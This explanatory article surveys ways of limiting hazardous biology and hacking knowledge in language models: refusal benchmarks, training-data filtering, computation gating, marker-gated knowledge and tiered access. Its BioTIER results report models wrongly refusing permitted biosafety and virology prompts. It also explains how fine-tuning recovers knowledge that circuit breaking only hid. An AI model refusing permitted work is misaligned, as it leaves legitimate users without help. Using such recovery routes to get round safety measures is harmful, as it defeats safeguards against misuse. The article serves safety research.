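The permitted prompts do much to define the boundary, because a developer who received only the forbidden prompts couldn't tell how far the ban should extend. Ten of the 24 themes in the permitted tier, including biosafety and general virology, lie close to the boundary. The writers also varied tone, length and directness so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to words such as "dangerous".

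Because reviewers had to agree on each prompt, those they disputed were presumably rewritten or dropped, so the finished set may make the boundary look clearer than specialists find it. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds involve subjective judgement and that borderline cases may remain.

### How 52 models did on both parts

Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. Three smaller language models voted on whether each response contained what the user asked for, unless a filter had blocked the response. A warning followed by the information counted as an answer, and a vague reply counted as a refusal. The team retested four of the 52 models on 2 July 2026.

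| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Same, 2 July | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | – | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

A program that refused everything would have the highest score in the second column and would get 73% of the whole set right (398 of 542), compared with about 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But it would be useless, like a lending model that satisfies a ban on certain inputs by refusing every applicant. A specification therefore needs a separate minimum score for each part of the set.

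Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 14 of the 398 restricted prompts and refused about 34 of the 144 permitted ones. Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to the boundary between permitted and restricted, so a student would be more likely to be refused an answer about biosafety than about cell division. Every model that refused more than 90% of the restricted prompts also refused about 10% or more of the permitted ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose by 28 percentage points while it still answered almost as many permitted prompts, so stricter limits don't always make a model less helpful.

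Sorting the prompts by theme also revealed a gap that an overall score would have hidden. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one restricted theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered.

BioTIER measures how models respond to the general public. If a verified virologist used a model that refused all 398 restricted prompts, 149 of those refusals (37%) would be mistakes. The test also covers only single questions in English and doesn't check whether answers are correct. A model that had never learned a forbidden topic might therefore fail by inventing an answer, even a worthless one. As a result, BioTIER can test only the fourth state.

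### Filtering the training data

WMDP, an earlier question set that specialists published in 2024, tests a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. The questions are proxies, meaning they cover knowledge related to weapons but are fairly harmless themselves. The multiple-choice format is a problem, though, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

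That figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP to define what a model should never learn. In two stages, they turned that definition into a decision about every document in a very large training set.

A language model built a blocklist by extracting key terms from the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP and cover the unwanted topics. A simple program searched the training data and flagged documents containing at least two of the terms. It left more than 90% of documents unflagged, so the second stage, which takes more compute, had to check fewer than 10%.

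In the second stage, a small language model identified which flagged documents were really about the unwanted topics. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts. This stage was needed because a term such as "pathogen" appears in hospital hygiene advice as well as in research that someone might misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The stricter filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from the data for a final phase. The milder filter added the second stage, a small language model, in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of documents there, so the second stage kept nearly half of those the blocklist alone would have removed. Running the filter took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and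 the second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the unwanted biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. To test whether the knowledge was really missing, the researchers trained the models further on documents about the unwanted topics. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, though the researchers acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms.

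A second comparison is between filtering, which keeps a model from ever learning unwanted material, and circuit breaking, which alters a finished model so that it scrambles its processing of that material. On ordinary questions, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers trained the models further on general encyclopaedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the unwanted biology and the filtered models did not. Articles on unrelated subjects couldn't have taught them that biology, so circuit breaking must have hidden it without removing it.

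The researchers also tried adding false documents about the unwanted topics, expecting these to make the knowledge even harder to acquire. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the unwanted biology. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess the answers.

### What the filter leaves unspecified

The definition of unwanted knowledge began as specialists' worries, which became questions and documents, then a list of words, and finally a small model's classification of each page. O'Brien and colleagues say that they did not address where to draw the boundary and used WMDP as their target. Their results show that developers can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a model, but not whether WMDP's creators chose the right one.

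The harm to legitimate users is also uncertain. The researchers used high-school and college questions to measure how much harmless biology the models had kept, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Yet a filter is most likely to remove useful knowledge in virology. A test like BioTIER's permitted tier, scored for correct answers, would show more about what legitimate users lose.

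Changing the definition later also takes much more work than changing a refusal rule. If specialists decide that an excluded topic was harmless, the developers have to train the model again on the material they left out.

### When the unwanted knowledge is a skill

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit its model Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which it could not recall once people had downloaded them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that this ability improved as training went on, partly because general training data contained material on security. It removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

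*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own hacking test. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

A particular fact is hard to work out without having read it, but a good programmer can learn a lot about breaking software from ordinary programming. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but they found it unreliable for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The comparison with biology isn't exact, because Moonshot built on an existing model that may already have learned about hacking in its earliest training.

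Whether 81% is a failure depends on the requirement. Maier reports that Moonshot didn't want open models to advance what AI can do in hacking, and that it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A model can meet that condition and still be very good at hacking. The condition also gets easier to meet each time a competitor releases a stronger model. A defender who wants to know how many software flaws an attacker could exploit needs an absolute limit as well.

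### Limiting the computation behind each request

Both of these methods produce one model with the same knowledge for everyone. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting what the model can access for each request. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user or program only the access it needs for its task.

Their design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as the user's role or how uncertain the model is. An allocator uses the signals to choose a privilege setting g, and an enforcer applies it inside the network. The aim is to

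minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀,

where E means an average over requests, r(x, y) scores the model's answer y to request x between 0 and 1, and u₀ is the average score the operator requires.

The enforcer works on the large tables of numbers that make up the network. It replaces a table W with a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and the setting determines how many of them the model may use:

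W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each bᵢ is a column of numbers and each aᵢ is a row. Lowering g removes pieces from the end, and raising it restores them, so the restriction is reversible. Rauba and colleagues train the model further at both full privilege and randomly chosen lower settings, because a model trained only at full privilege can break down when it loses pieces.

Suppose 80 of 100 requests need a setting of 100 and the other 20 need 700. If every request gets the same setting and all must succeed, the average is 700. An allocator that identifies the hard requests in advance can lower the average to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 700 = 220. In practice, the allocator may have to start with a low setting and raise it when the model seems uncertain, which takes extra computation.

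In tests on a model with a billion parameters, lower settings reduced accuracy on difficult problems first, and the model could still solve easy ones. The researchers also restricted selected parts of an even smaller model, which lowered its scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. They then trained simple programs to find the missing information inside a restricted network. These programs did badly at low settings, which suggests that the restriction had suppressed the ability itself and hadn't just made the model decline to answer.

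The objective doesn't account for danger. It gives more computation to harder requests, even harmless ones such as a difficult proof, so an allocator that followed the formula alone could answer an easy but dangerous question at low privilege. Someone still has to define the forbidden knowledge and either build that definition into the signals or score forbidden answers as failures. "Chemistry" is also a much coarser category than BioTIER's tiers. Rauba and colleagues caution that suppressed abilities may be recoverable and that the approach's limits are still unknown.

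### Keeping knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows what it is refusing. During additional training, they placed a marker before sentences that a scoring program rated as hazardous. They then trained the model to answer a set of questions correctly when the marker came first and to refuse the same questions without it. The company running the model controls the marker and leaves it out for the public, so the model refuses these questions by default.

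The researchers asked open-ended questions from WMDP and a standard virology exam to see how far refusals extended to harmless material. In the table, "usable detail" is the share of WMDP responses that at least one of three language models flagged as containing practical hazardous information.

| Version of the model | WMDP: refused | WMDP: usable detail | Virology: refused | Virology: correct |
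|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Trained only to refuse | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Knowledge removed afterwards | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| Marker | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

The version with its knowledge "removed" got only 8.4% of the WMDP questions right, but 13.8% of its responses still contained usable detail. A wrong answer can still be unsafe, so a test for removal has to check the content of answers as well as their accuracy.

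The marker preserved more useful virology knowledge than the other methods, but the model still refused almost a third of the exam questions. The marker is a promising compromise for a company that runs the model on its own computers. Lee and colleagues say that it doesn't protect a model once other people have its weights. Filtering has a clear advantage for those models because it leaves much less knowledge to recover. The two approaches haven't been compared directly, since the marker study tested its method against removal and refusal training but not against filtered data.

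This method set the boundary using two lists of keywords and a threshold. At the threshold that worked best on multiple-choice questions, the program marked 40.5% of the sentences in the WMDP documents. Marking more made the model worse at virology, and marking fewer let more hazardous answers through. The researchers chose the threshold by its effect on scores, and they say that no one has yet found a better way to set the boundary for each use.

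### Why restricting documents isn't enough

Many organisations connect a language model to a collection of approved documents and instruct it to answer only from those. Removing a document from the collection stops the model from looking it up but doesn't erase anything the model learned from it in training. For example, a hospital's chatbot might still repeat an outdated drug guideline that the hospital has removed from the collection, if the guideline was in the model's training data.

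A citation doesn't prove where an answer came from either. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, point out that a passage can support a statement even if the model produced the statement from memory and attached the passage afterwards. They cite research in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on.

The hospital can test this by changing a dose in a trial copy of a document and checking whether the model's answer changes too. In five such trials by Ozturk and Aydiner, the answer followed the altered document every time. This is weak evidence, because there were only five trials and both researchers work for the system's developer. They also planned to test whether their system keeps to its authorised sources, but hadn't done so. The hospital should also remove a document and ask about its contents. If the model still gives the dose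 from that document, the restriction hasn't worked.

Filtered models have the opposite weakness, since they can still use the missing facts when a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a 1,000-question test from research summaries and gave it to their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. That is a problem if a model can search the open web. It could be useful in a closed service, and the researchers suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents. Access to the documents would then determine what the model could tell each person, as long as the model hadn't learned the same material in training.

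### Weighing access against misuse

The calculation that set the lender's limit on default risk also shows why different people might get different answers to the same question. Here p is the chance that the person asking intends harm, h is the harm that an answer would add in that case, and b is the benefit of answering a legitimate user. Refusing is better when

p > b / (b + h).

If the harm is a million times the benefit, refusal makes sense once more than about one asker in a million is malicious. Checking askers' identity and employer lowers the share who are malicious, which can justify answering a virologist but not an anonymous user. For the top tier, the harm may be so large that no practical check lowers that share enough.

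People can accept this reasoning and still disagree, because nobody knows p or h accurately. The harm should include only what the model adds to what a person could already find or do. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which help from language models did not significantly improve novices' overall performance in laboratory work, although some steps showed signs of improvement. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones. It could also easily have missed a real effect, because many participants failed to complete the work, with or without AI help.

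One company's limits also have less effect if the same answer is available elsewhere. Only 10 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models. This strengthens the case for a shared minimum standard, which Marshall and colleagues favour, though they warn that identical limits could give every model the same blind spots.

Tiered access is hard to run fairly. Marshall and colleagues note that people may share credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and that confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. They recommend opening the middle tier to verified scientists with institutional oversight. That suits a professor at a large university better than an independent researcher or a doctor in a country with few recognised institutions. Rauba and colleagues warn that their own method could be used to create discriminatory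 access tiers or hidden censorship.

### Who draws the line

So far, the people who build the limits have mostly decided where to set them. Moonshot decided how much hacking ability was acceptable in its own product. SecureBio consulted more widely, developing its tiers with policy organisations and university experts. Several AI companies helped fund the work, but according to Marshall and colleagues they had no role in the tiers or the prompts. The specialists were well qualified to judge what could cause a catastrophe, but they had less authority to decide how much inconvenience teachers, physicians and students should accept to prevent it. Marshall and colleagues don't describe asking those groups.

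Public lists of dangerous organisms are one outside authority for setting these limits. BioTIER labels the prompts that involve organisms on the American and Australia Group lists. But the lists don't specify which facts about those organisms are too dangerous to share, and many laboratory methods apply to both harmless and dangerous organisms.

Secrecy makes the line harder to challenge. SecureBio releases the prompts only to approved organisations. This is sensible because a public list of the most dangerous questions could be misused, but it means a scientist who gets a refusal can't look up which tier the question fell into or why. A company could let that scientist appeal to an independent reviewer who has seen the full criteria. It could then add wrongly refused questions to the permitted set, where they would count in the next test.
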